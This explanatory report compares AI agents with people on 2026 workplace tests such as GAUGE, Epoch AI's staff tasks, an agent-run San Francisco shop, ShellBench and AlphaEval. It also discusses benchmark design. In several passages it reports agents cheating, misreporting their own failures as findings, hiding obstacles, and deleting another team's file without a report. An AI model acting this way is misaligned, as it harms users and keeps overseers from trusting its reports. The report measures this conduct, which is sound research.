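Each agent had 30 minutes per attempt and at most 50 turns with its tools. People had no such time limit, and the median attempt took 200 minutes for seniors, 243 for juniors and 273 for students.

The limits hardly constrained Fable 5, which used about nine turns per task. The researchers report its time as both 20 minutes and a median of about eight, either of which is well under the 30-minute limit. It was told to "work efficiently" and not to ask questions, and might have done better if told to keep checking and revising. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, used almost all its turns. In a valuation of General Motors, it noticed that its balance sheet didn't balance and ran out of turns while looking for the cause.

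A bigger handicap was that the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could, because it made responses too slow for their servers. It couldn't be switched off in Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, which came first and fourth. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 41.3, while Kimi K3, which ran without extended reasoning, scored 34.7. Two models are not much evidence, but extended reasoning seems likely to help with forecasting a company's margins. Most of the 24 scores therefore probably understate what the models could do, and Fable 5's lead may come partly from its extended reasoning.

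### How far to trust the model judge

Three experts graded 460 of the items the judge handles. The judge matched their consensus 86.7% of the time, compared with 89.4% agreement between the experts. Agreement was lowest on valuation, at 82.9%. The researchers received only summary figures, so nobody can examine the individual disagreements.

Matching a consensus is also weaker evidence when more than one grade is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the usual validation methods can select a model judge that performs 34% worse than one chosen by a method that allows several correct ratings. In GAUGE, analysts can differ on the cost of capital, but the quality of an argument still has only one correct grade.

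Anthropic made both the judge and the two highest-scoring agents, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. To test for favouritism, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade 96 of the spreadsheets. Its grades matched the original judge's 73.5% of the time. It was stricter overall, taking about five points off the judged items, but it was about as strict with Anthropic's models as with the others. It also ranked Fable 5 first, ahead of itself. Favouritism towards Anthropic is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ranking.

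The second judge graded only agents' work, so this check can't show whether Opus 4.8 grades spreadsheets made by people and by models by the same standard. Having the second judge grade the human spreadsheets too would be worthwhile, because their scores are oddly high. GAUGE was also written by people with a tie to a model developer, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the comparison.

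### The attempt to train the gap away

The researchers tried to close the gap with material from 200 companies that were not in the test. They first gave an agent tables of typical assumptions for each industry, and its marks for valuation judgement rose by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.7). Worked examples raised them by 1.0 point, which could be chance.

They then fine-tuned a model on 146 complete attempts at valuing other companies. On 15 test tasks, its marks for valuation rose by 8.4 points, but its marks for assumptions fell by 4.9. Its overall score changed by −0.8 (interval −3.6 to 2.0). In both experiments, the gains were mostly on items that GAUGE scores by ranges. The researchers conclude that the model learned where professionals' numbers usually lie, but not the judgement behind them.

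This was a weak test of whether training can improve judgement, because the 146 attempts used for training came from Claude Opus 4.8 rather than professionals. That model passed only 68% of the judgement items. The researchers also selected the attempts by their scores on the code checks, which mostly reward sound construction. A model trained on these attempts had little chance to learn what a senior analyst would do differently.

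A better experiment would train a model on senior analysts' spreadsheets and their reasons for each assumption, or on their corrections to a junior analyst's draft. The smaller experiment with industry tables is more encouraging for companies that use agents, because they could supply their own assumptions without training a model. But an agent that knows the usual range can still choose a poor figure for an unusual company, and a reviewer would be less likely to notice.

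GAUGE's results date from July 2026 and don't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models still do poorly on some financial modelling. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written spreadsheet tasks, Snorkel AI lists a top pass rate of 15.8%, for OpenAI's Astra in Codex, and 7.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. These pass rates can't be converted into GAUGE scores, so they don't show whether newer models now match the senior analysts.

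## Work inside real organisations: Epoch AI's staff tasks and a shop run by an agent

GAUGE ends when the analyst or agent submits a valuation. In a job, colleagues then comment on the work and compare it with how the organisation usually does things, and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

Two experiments in 2026 came closer to these conditions. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, and no model met its standard for an employee. A start-up put an agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, which has lost money. Neither experiment has published results for people in the same position, so it is hard to tell whether a person would have done better.

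### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and its staff produce reports, charts and interactive data tools. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his regular tasks to agents. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected agents to manage them by the end of the decade. In an article for Epoch AI, he proposed repeating such tests regularly, because benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same bottlenecks.

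The next round, in October, was larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received about as much context as a new hire would, along with their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

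The tasks therefore include house standards and some of the organisation's history, but no colleagues to consult. The models had to work out the house style from examples, whereas a new designer could also show someone a sketch.

Epoch scored the work against the criteria it would apply to an employee, and it considers a task ready to automate only if a model scores 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65%. In November, Hong reported results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities. These models also fell short of the employee standard. They may still have been better than the earlier models, because a model can improve a great deal without reaching 100% on any task.

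### A faulty experiment and a cluttered graphic

One of the October tasks involved running a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues describe how Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A mistake like this can spoil a study. Suppose the models would have answered 80% of the questions correctly with enough room to finish. If the cut-off runs were typical, the measured score would have been only about 62% (0.78 × 80%). A colleague who read the report without checking the raw runs might well have believed that score.

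People also make this kind of mistake, as the faulty grading in CORE-Bench showed. Astra's error means someone needs to check its experiments, but it doesn't show that Astra makes such errors more often than a junior researcher does.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at deciding what to investigate or what a result meant. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues suspect that the 65% average partly reflects success on the easier criteria. If so, the remaining 35% could take a person much more than 35% of the time needed for the whole task. METR's staff similarly found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both organisations study AI, so their agreement is weak evidence about research in other fields.

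In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but put so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Choosing what to leave out takes contextual judgement, and Fable 5.1 evidently did not learn from the examples how selective to be.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 did it well enough. The model can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. That change in how Epoch works is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score. A basic chart is quicker to check than a pilot experiment, which requires going through the settings and failed runs.

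### What eleven tasks can support

In October, none of the leading models produced work good enough to use without revision. With only 11 tasks, that result is compatible with a model meeting the standard on up to about 24% of similar tasks. The test had only about two tasks per area, so it can't reliably show whether models are better at, say, research reports than at data tools.

Removing the tasks that models can do also makes the average hard to compare over time. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it and adds harder ones, the average could stay at 65% even as the organisation automates more of its work. A running count of the tasks it has handed over to models would be a useful second measure.

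The summary of the October round omits who the graders were and whether they knew which work came from a model. Graders who knew might have looked harder for faults in the model's work, particularly when the question was whether AI could do their own jobs. This matters more for the graphic than for the experiment, because any grader would count a run that returns no answer as a fault.

The standard is harder to interpret because work that needed revision counted as a failure. Managers often ask employees to revise a first draft, and new hires probably get more corrections than most. The designer's clean chart is only one example, from someone who presumably knew the house style, so it doesn't show how many of the criteria a typical new hire would meet in a single attempt without asking for help.

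Epoch was advertising jobs in research, design, product and media in October, so it could fairly easily give some of the same tasks to applicants or new staff, under the same conditions, and mix their work with the models' before grading. If new hires averaged 95%, the models would be far behind. If they averaged 70%, the main difference between them and the models might be that people improve after a round of comments, and the next test should give the models comments too.

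The results suggest only that an organisation like Epoch could not leave these tasks to the models of autumn 2026 without someone checking and correcting the work.

### An agent opens a shop

Epoch's tasks ended when the model submitted its work, so a bad decision could not cause trouble a month later, as it can in a shop. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card and told it to open the shop for less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, according to SFist (2026).

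The agent completed many individual steps. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, citing the company's launch post, reports that the agent found painters on Yelp. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* adds that the agent advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by video call with its camera off, and hired two full-time employees. But it failed to schedule any staff for the opening.

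Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes many candles, no price tags and high prices. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. One founder, Axel Backlund, said Luna could buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff, but that making a profit might need something more strategic.

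Business was still slow in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who walked in on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The reporter had to order a soda called Olipop from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

### How much the shop lost

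The shop reportedly lost $62,000 in four months, but this figure is hard to confirm. It appears in a summary at the top of Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay about artificial general intelligence. The same sentence attributes the loss to poor judgement, including late rent and careless approval of leave, but cites no source.

The SFGate reporter, however, saw on monitors in the shop that Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 after five months, a drop of $40,000. The Huxiu summary may have reported the money left as the money lost, since the balance would have been a little over $60,000 at about that time.

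However, $40,000 seems too small to cover all the shop's costs. Two full-time employees on $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over five months, leaving only about $5,000 for rent, decorating, stock and the fees for running the model. The displayed balance may therefore leave out some costs, and full accounts could show a loss of $62,000 or more. The shop has clearly lost money, but the published figures don't show how much.

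### How much Luna decided

Andon Labs says its businesses have no human decision-makers. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, messages to customers and deliveries, while people do the physical work.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, is the closest thing to an account from the shop itself. It describes dozens of decisions a day about things like prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. Luna asks a human "Board" for help when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post was written in response to a request for logs separating human decisions from the agent's, but it gives examples instead, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, and the logs would show much more reliably who made which decisions.

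The SFGate reporter had the opposite impression, that people had to approve every decision. A clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he felt almost as if he were running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna tracked deliveries and dealt with suppliers. In photos of the floor, it also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back, because that would have left the sales floor unattended.

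In these cases the clerk's judgement made up for flaws in Luna's. A shop with less experienced staff might have done worse with the same agent, so the results depend on the employees as well as the model and harness.

In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna repeatedly warned the employee and then recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out.

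Luna may have lost track of the lateness policy because of how its harness stores and retrieves old documents. Harness changes greatly improved models' results on ARC-AGI-3, and the company could try changing Luna's harness to show it the staff policies whenever it reviews attendance. That might not help with problems that no written policy covers.

The complaint about leave is less clear-cut. The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off. An owner could see the same flexibility as careless. To judge Luna's decisions, we would need to know whether the shop was short-staffed on the days in question.

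### Vending machines before the shop

Andon Labs had started with a much simpler test, Vending-Bench, an early 2025 simulation in which a model runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The human comparison included only one person, who turned $500 into $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it ended with $476, less than it had started with.

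A much older model than the one behind Luna therefore beat a person at running a simulated business, though a single beginner is a very weak baseline. The simulation also supplied customers as long as the machine held suitable goods at reasonable prices, while Luna had to persuade people on a shopping street to come in.

Real customers also bargain. In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend put Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's office, where it sold some goods below cost and gave in to requests for discounts. Later that year, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent had $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80, but reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. The items it gave away included a PlayStation, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

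The reporters were trying to trick the agent, which most customers don't do. But almost any shopkeeper would have refused to give everything away, so the lack of a human baseline hardly matters here. It matters more for Andon Market, where a sensible person could also have lost money.

### What a human manager would have earned

New shops often lose money at first, because the owner pays for decorating, stock and rent before there are any regular customers. A shop that spends $15,000 a month on wages and rent, and keeps half of every sale after paying for the goods, would need $30,000 in sales a month, or about $1,000 a day, to break even. Early on, Andon Market had made about $2,000 in sales in total.

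A person might have sold more by choosing more useful goods and putting prices on them. But a manager paid $6,000 a month would cost $24,000 over four months. To lose less than Luna did, the manager would have to bring in enough extra profit to cover the difference between that salary and the cost of running the model. That difference may be smaller than one would expect, because the SFGate reporter found that the shop's revenue was far below its AI costs.

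The founders may also care less about profit than an ordinary owner would. Andon Labs makes money by testing AI companies' models on real-world tasks, and Backlund has described the shop as a way "to show the world what will soon be possible". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. If the founders insisted that customers order by telephone, for example, the inconvenience is part of the demonstration, not Luna's error.

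A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona has a similar problem. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the model often costs as much as the day's revenue or more. A cheaper model would not make the café profitable, because ten sales at $6 each bring in only $60, which would pay a barista on $20 an hour for three hours. The café needs more customers, and only a comparison with other managers could show whether a person would have attracted them.

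In Epoch AI's test of the card game *Slay the Spire*, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where the best model won 20%. Mantell and Stewart report that top human players win an estimated 85% at that difficulty. Without that estimate, readers couldn't tell whether 20% was poor play or close to the best possible.

One shop can't provide such an estimate, even if Andon Labs replaced Luna with a person. The new manager would inherit Luna's stock and reputation, and sales might change with the season. A better experiment would be to open several similar businesses at once and assign people to manage half of them and agents to manage the rest, with the same budgets and the same rules about what staff may do.

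Suppose the monthly profits of similar new shops have a standard deviation of $5,000. With one shop in each group, the margin of error on the difference in average profit would be about $14,000 a month, which is too wide to be useful. With ten in each group, it would fall to about $4,400. Using vending machines instead of shops would make ten pairs affordable.

In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents, partly to run many more experiments. Andon Labs could ask some applicants to keep their human managers for the first few months, and compare their accounts with those of businesses that switch immediately.

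## Errors that recur across the tests

Agents make the same few kinds of error in tests of very different work. The table lists the six kinds, each with an example from the earlier tests.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong premise | DAYJOB: an agent accepted a doubtful diagnosis |
| Missing something the request didn't mention | APEX-Agents: agents often didn't look for house rules in old messages |
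| Building a consistent analysis on an early mistake | DAYJOB: an agent miscounted printed checks and recommended the dearer option |
| Declaring work finished without checking it | GAUGE: an agent submitted a valuation that failed its own balance checks |
| Handing in something unusable | Remote Labor Index: 17.6% of agents' work in 2025 had corrupt or unusable files |
| Succeeding on one run and failing on the next | APEX-Agents: the most consistent model passed only 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts |

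One failure can belong to several kinds. The bathroom picture GPT-5.5 substituted for a render was useless to a builder and missed the reason the client wanted a render. An agent that fails to ask questions, as agents did in HiL-Bench, is also more likely to keep a wrong premise to the end.

### Wrong premises and early mistakes

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) tested six models from early 2026 in four commercial harnesses, using 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 64.4 out of 100. The paper describes six types of failure: early mistakes that spread, poor subjective judgement, failed searches, contradictions between sections, misread constraints and unusable formats.

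An early mistake does the most damage when later steps depend on it. In the clinical trial tasks, the agent works out when a patient's visits are due, counting from Day 1 of treatment. If it takes the wrong date as Day 1, every later visit date is wrong too. The arithmetic may still be correct, so a reviewer who checks only that could miss the error. Contradictions are easier for a careful reader to catch. Some investment reports, for example, put a market's size at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later.

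Some purchasing tasks had conflicting requirements that no choice of parts could satisfy. In most responses, the agents offered a solution instead of reporting the conflict. A buyer who trusted such an answer could order parts that don't meet the specification.

A model can take a wrong premise from memory. When a task required the latest funding round of Harvey AI, which makes software for lawyers, Opus 4.6 described an earlier round. The model gave the company's valuation as about $3 billion instead of $8 billion and didn't warn that the figure might be old.

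Agents also tend to trust incomplete data. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 382 tasks in simulated workplaces such as an emergency department, with a language model simulating the software that the agent used. In some runs, the software returned visible errors such as timeouts. In others, it silently left out part of the data, such as by returning only the first one or two items of a list. On average, nine models completed 67.5% of the tasks when the software had no faults, 62.6% when it returned visible errors and 53.4% when it silently left out data.

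Agents could recover from either fault by repeating the request, so their lower score with silent gaps suggests that they often didn't notice the gaps. Some gaps may have been impossible to notice, and a person might miss them too, since a list cut to two items can look complete.

### Unstated requirements and subjective criteria

Agents do worse when they have to judge for themselves what matters. In AlphaEval's hiring tasks, scores were two to three times higher when the criteria were quantifiable, such as five years' experience with Python, than when agents had to assess a candidate's leadership potential. Lu and colleagues report this ratio only for hiring, so it may not hold for other work.

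The best agent averaged 38.9 out of 100 on the hiring tasks. In one task, the agent chose six of 24 applicants for an internship and was scored on how well its choices matched the company's real interview list. If that list also had six names, choosing at random would match a quarter of them on average.

A low score here doesn't prove poor judgement, because a second recruiter might also have chosen different people. The agents' inconsistency is better evidence of poor judgement. An agent might favour technical depth in one applicant and breadth of experience in another from the same batch, which would be hard to defend whichever applicants the company preferred.

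Everyday requests leave requirements unstated too. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The typical request is 43 words long, and the agent works in a folder of about 188 files, some of them out of date. The December edition covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses, up from 53,100 attempts by 12 models in November.

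In one task, the agent's plan has to allow for collecting a child from school between 3:45 and 4:10 pm, with a backup arranged in time. The plan failed this criterion in 646 of 846 attempts (76%). A plan could fail by omitting the pickup or by including it without a backup, so the figure doesn't show how often agents left out the pickup.

### Correct work that fails another criterion

A ShellBench attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and 42.9% of attempts passed. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8% but had the best result at the highest reasoning setting, 66.4%.

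Many of the failures would hardly bother the user. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits several people's budgets, diets and journeys, and name the files that determined the choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name all the necessary files. The request asked for the files, so this was a real omission, but the restaurant was still right. Since 77 of the 100 tasks have a criterion of this kind, the overall pass rate probably understates how often the main answer was right.

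Mistakes that could cause trouble matter more. About half of the criteria in ShellBench's rubrics concern safety, such as not passing on private information or not recommending that the user pay an invoice twice. Models failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts and in 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion. Among those correct attempts, the rate was 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 6.8% for Fable 5.2 and 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

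These safety figures are uncertain because a model judge did most of the grading. When people rechecked a sample, they confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures the judge had found, but they overturned 3 of its 84 passes on safety criteria. Passes are much more common than failures, so a small share of wrong passes could outnumber the wrongly reported failures. The true rate could be higher or lower than 17.1%.

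### Succeeding every time

If its failures are independent, an agent that prepares a weekly report correctly 90% of the time has about a 43% chance of getting eight reports in a row right (0.9⁸). To have a 90% chance of eight correct reports, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

An agent's failures are often not independent, because some tasks are consistently too hard for it. If an agent always succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate is 90%, and it will also succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. The user then needs to find out which tasks not to give it.

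ShellBench's results lie between these two cases. The researchers ran each task three times with the same model, harness and reasoning setting:

| Result | All models and harnesses | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra if its runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt passes | 42.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one of three passes | 59.9% | 75.1% | 95% |
| All three pass | 26.5% | 48.8% | 24% |

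GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on about half of the tasks, failed all three on a quarter, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. Running it again would therefore help with only some of its failures, and the user would have to recognise which attempt was right. Some of the mixed results may come from the judge, which can grade the same work differently.

Companies that build AI products notice this unevenness. Of the 27 that Lu and colleagues surveyed, 16 named unstable or inconsistent output as a main technical challenge, more than named any other problem.

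### Cheating and obstacles left unmentioned

An agent can also cheat and then present the work as finished. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

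The cheating rate varies widely by model. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An average over 25 scenarios can hide frequent cheating in one of them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests. Some cheating may also go undetected. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a model to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and treats the results as lower bounds for this reason.

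An agent can follow the rules and still leave out something the user needs to know. OpenAI reported in November that its new GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work in two of its tests, although the same models rarely cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios. If an agent can't find one of the files it needs and doesn't mention this, the user may take a partial result for a complete one.

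### Which errors have faded

Errors that a client would notice at once have declined the most. In 2024, agents working from screenshots often couldn't click in the right place, and in 2025 more than a third of agents' freelance projects had missing or incomplete parts. In ShellBench, only 940 of the 84,600 attempts (1.1%) failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues take as a sign that the agent handed in nothing. More than half of those came from four of the 94 combinations of model and harness, so a poor fit between the two may have caused many of them.

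Models now fail to ask less often on HiL-Bench, where the top score has risen to almost 80%. The best models now rarely cheat on Gray Swan's test, although METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often as recently as June.

Errors that are hard to see in finished work have lasted longer. On AA-Briefcase, stronger models had mostly stopped handing in unusable files, but they still overlooked requirements stated only in the source files. On ShellBench, omissions and uneven results remain common in models from late 2026. The evidence on early mistakes and silent gaps in data is older, because AlphaEval and OccuBench tested models from early 2026. Claude Opus improved from 61.3% to 71.5% over three versions on OccuBench's tasks without faults, and current models may well handle the faults better too.

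### Where people make the same errors

In GAUGE, people's finished valuations triggered caps for serious faults more often than Claude Fable 5's did, although the caps also penalised unusual layouts. People leave out important facts too. In Zhou's study, they often did so when replying to agents' wrong plans, but they were answering questions rather than doing the whole job, so their rate of omissions can't be compared directly with an agent's.

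AlphaEval, ShellBench, OccuBench and Gray Swan's tracker report error rates for agents but not for people doing the same tasks. A human assistant given 188 files and a 43-word request would surely forget to name a source sometimes, and might also overlook a school pickup. Reliability across repeated attempts is harder to compare, because a person remembers earlier attempts, while an agent usually starts afresh. Testers could instead give people several similar tasks and count how often each person gets all of them right.

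## How the design of a test changes the answer

Whether models beat people can depend on details that most test reports leave out. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people and 20 models the same 960 questions about pictures. Thirteen models scored higher than people when people saw each picture for only 80 milliseconds, but only six did when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

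Most of the 20 models are small or old, so the counts are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But both comparisons used the same models and questions. Choices about tasks, context, budget and grading can also decide the result, in favour of either the models or people.

### Which people, and under what conditions

People answered 66.9% of the questions correctly after a glimpse and 81.0% with unlimited time. Readers of other benchmarks usually can't tell which kind of human score they are looking at. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this type and found that 52 gave no human score, another 28 gave one without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit. These omissions don't show that the studies were careless.

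Even unlimited time doesn't guarantee a high human score. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions. They saw the pictures at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. Whether a model that scored 80% would appear to exceed people therefore depends on which human score is used.

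The choice of people to compare a model with affects the result just as much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a claim about people in general, but few such adults could value a company, so a model could easily beat them at GAUGE and still do worse than a junior analyst.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, sets a much higher human baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with experience of their tasks, paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best of at least two attempts as the human score. If two people each succeed on 55% of tasks, independently of each other, taking the better attempt raises the score to about 80% (1 − 0.45²).

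The people in *TasteVal* had a model to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other AI agents, people could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. That raises the human score and changes the question to whether a person adds anything to the agent. The agent did worse than the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks. Its score was the average of three successful builds, which overstates its performance if other builds failed.

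Short time limits and flat fees for human participants favour the models, as they probably did in ARC-AGI-3, where people had little reason to save moves. Giving people enough time and suitable pay is expensive on long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to make time. The programmers who accept may not be the most sought-after.

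Some testers use a human score they didn't measure themselves. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, takes its human scores from earlier studies. Its pictures for one task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, which would make the agents look better than they should. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes AI look worse than it should by setting the human score at 100% for office and household tasks. It does so because people routinely do these tasks, but the students who tried OSWorld failed more than a quarter of its simple tasks.

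### How the choice of tasks can reverse the result

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and never on the other 40, while a person succeeds on 55% of any set of tasks. The agent leads 60% to 55%. If the testers then drop 30 of the tasks the agent passes, to keep the test hard, the agent trails 43% to 55%. If they had instead dropped 30 of the tasks the agent fails, perhaps because those looked broken, it would have led 86% to 55%.

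| Tasks in the test | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 55% |
| Without 30 that the agent passes | 30 of 70 (43%) | 55% |
| Without 30 that the agent fails | 60 of 70 (86%) | 55% |

The agent's ability is the same in every row. Many of the tests in earlier sections resemble the middle row. HiL-Bench kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking questions, and the Remote Labor Index left out writing because AI could already do much of it. Brand and Burnham report that the tasks in APEX-Agents were made harder using language models, and that it is unclear how far this took the tasks from ordinary work.

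The example assumes that the person does equally well on any set of tasks. If the tasks that defeat agents are also hard for people, dropping the easy ones lowers both scores and may not change which is higher. Kang and colleagues found only partial overlap between the questions that were hard for models and those that were hard for people. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. For the stronger models, 76% of those questions came from three benchmarks that supplied only 30% of the test. A test built from only those three would have been much more favourable to the models.

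*Humanity's First Exam*, from Google DeepMind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), contains 544 simple questions on which a leading model's failure would be surprising, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across four related questions. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how often they matter in ordinary use.

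### Context, harness and budget

Complete instructions help a model most when it is compared with a person who already knows the background. The professional who wrote a GDPval task had that knowledge, so the long prompt mainly helped the model. A newcomer would have needed the background as much as the model did. *AppSci-Bench* partly avoids this problem by letting human participants question the same simulated business user as the agent.

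A poor harness makes models look worse than they are, as the two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show. Brand and Burnham found less obvious handicaps in other tests. The first APEX-Agents harness gave models 79 tools, many of which only repackaged common Python libraries that the models could have used directly. The Linux desktop in the Remote Labor Index couldn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use weaker substitutes.

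Trying many harnesses and reporting only the best score overstates a model's ability. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks with each of ten harnesses, and has a 60% chance of success on every task whichever harness it uses. The best of the ten scores would be about 67% on average. Reporting that score favours the model in a comparison with people, who rarely get ten tries at a test.

Giving people and agents the same budget can favour agents even more. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so the 13.6 hours a person needs for a typical DAYJOB healthcare task would cost at least $680. An agent's attempt costs about $7, so $680 would buy about 97 attempts. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the good ones, and checking them takes paid time too. On OSWorld 2.0 the advantage almost disappeared, because an attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 and a person's 1.6 hours would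 have cost $80 at $50 an hour.

### Faulty tasks and faulty grading

Each grading method has its own bias. The Remote Labor Index's model judge passed too much of the models' work. DAYJOB requires an attempt to meet every criterion, which makes even reliable work look poor. GAUGE's ranges reward people and models that choose the usual numbers.

Mistakes in the tasks and the grading are also common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding them and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. These mistakes raised some scores and lowered others. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat one based on GPT-4o, because the test included impossible requests and counted an unchanged database as success. In the original OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome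 tasks, which lowered one agent's score in that category by 28 points.

Expert review can miss faults in a benchmark. Nine specialists helped to review ScienceAgentBench, but Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to check it and found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checked for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

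Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did the same on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. OpenAI, a model developer, published two audits of coding tests: *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

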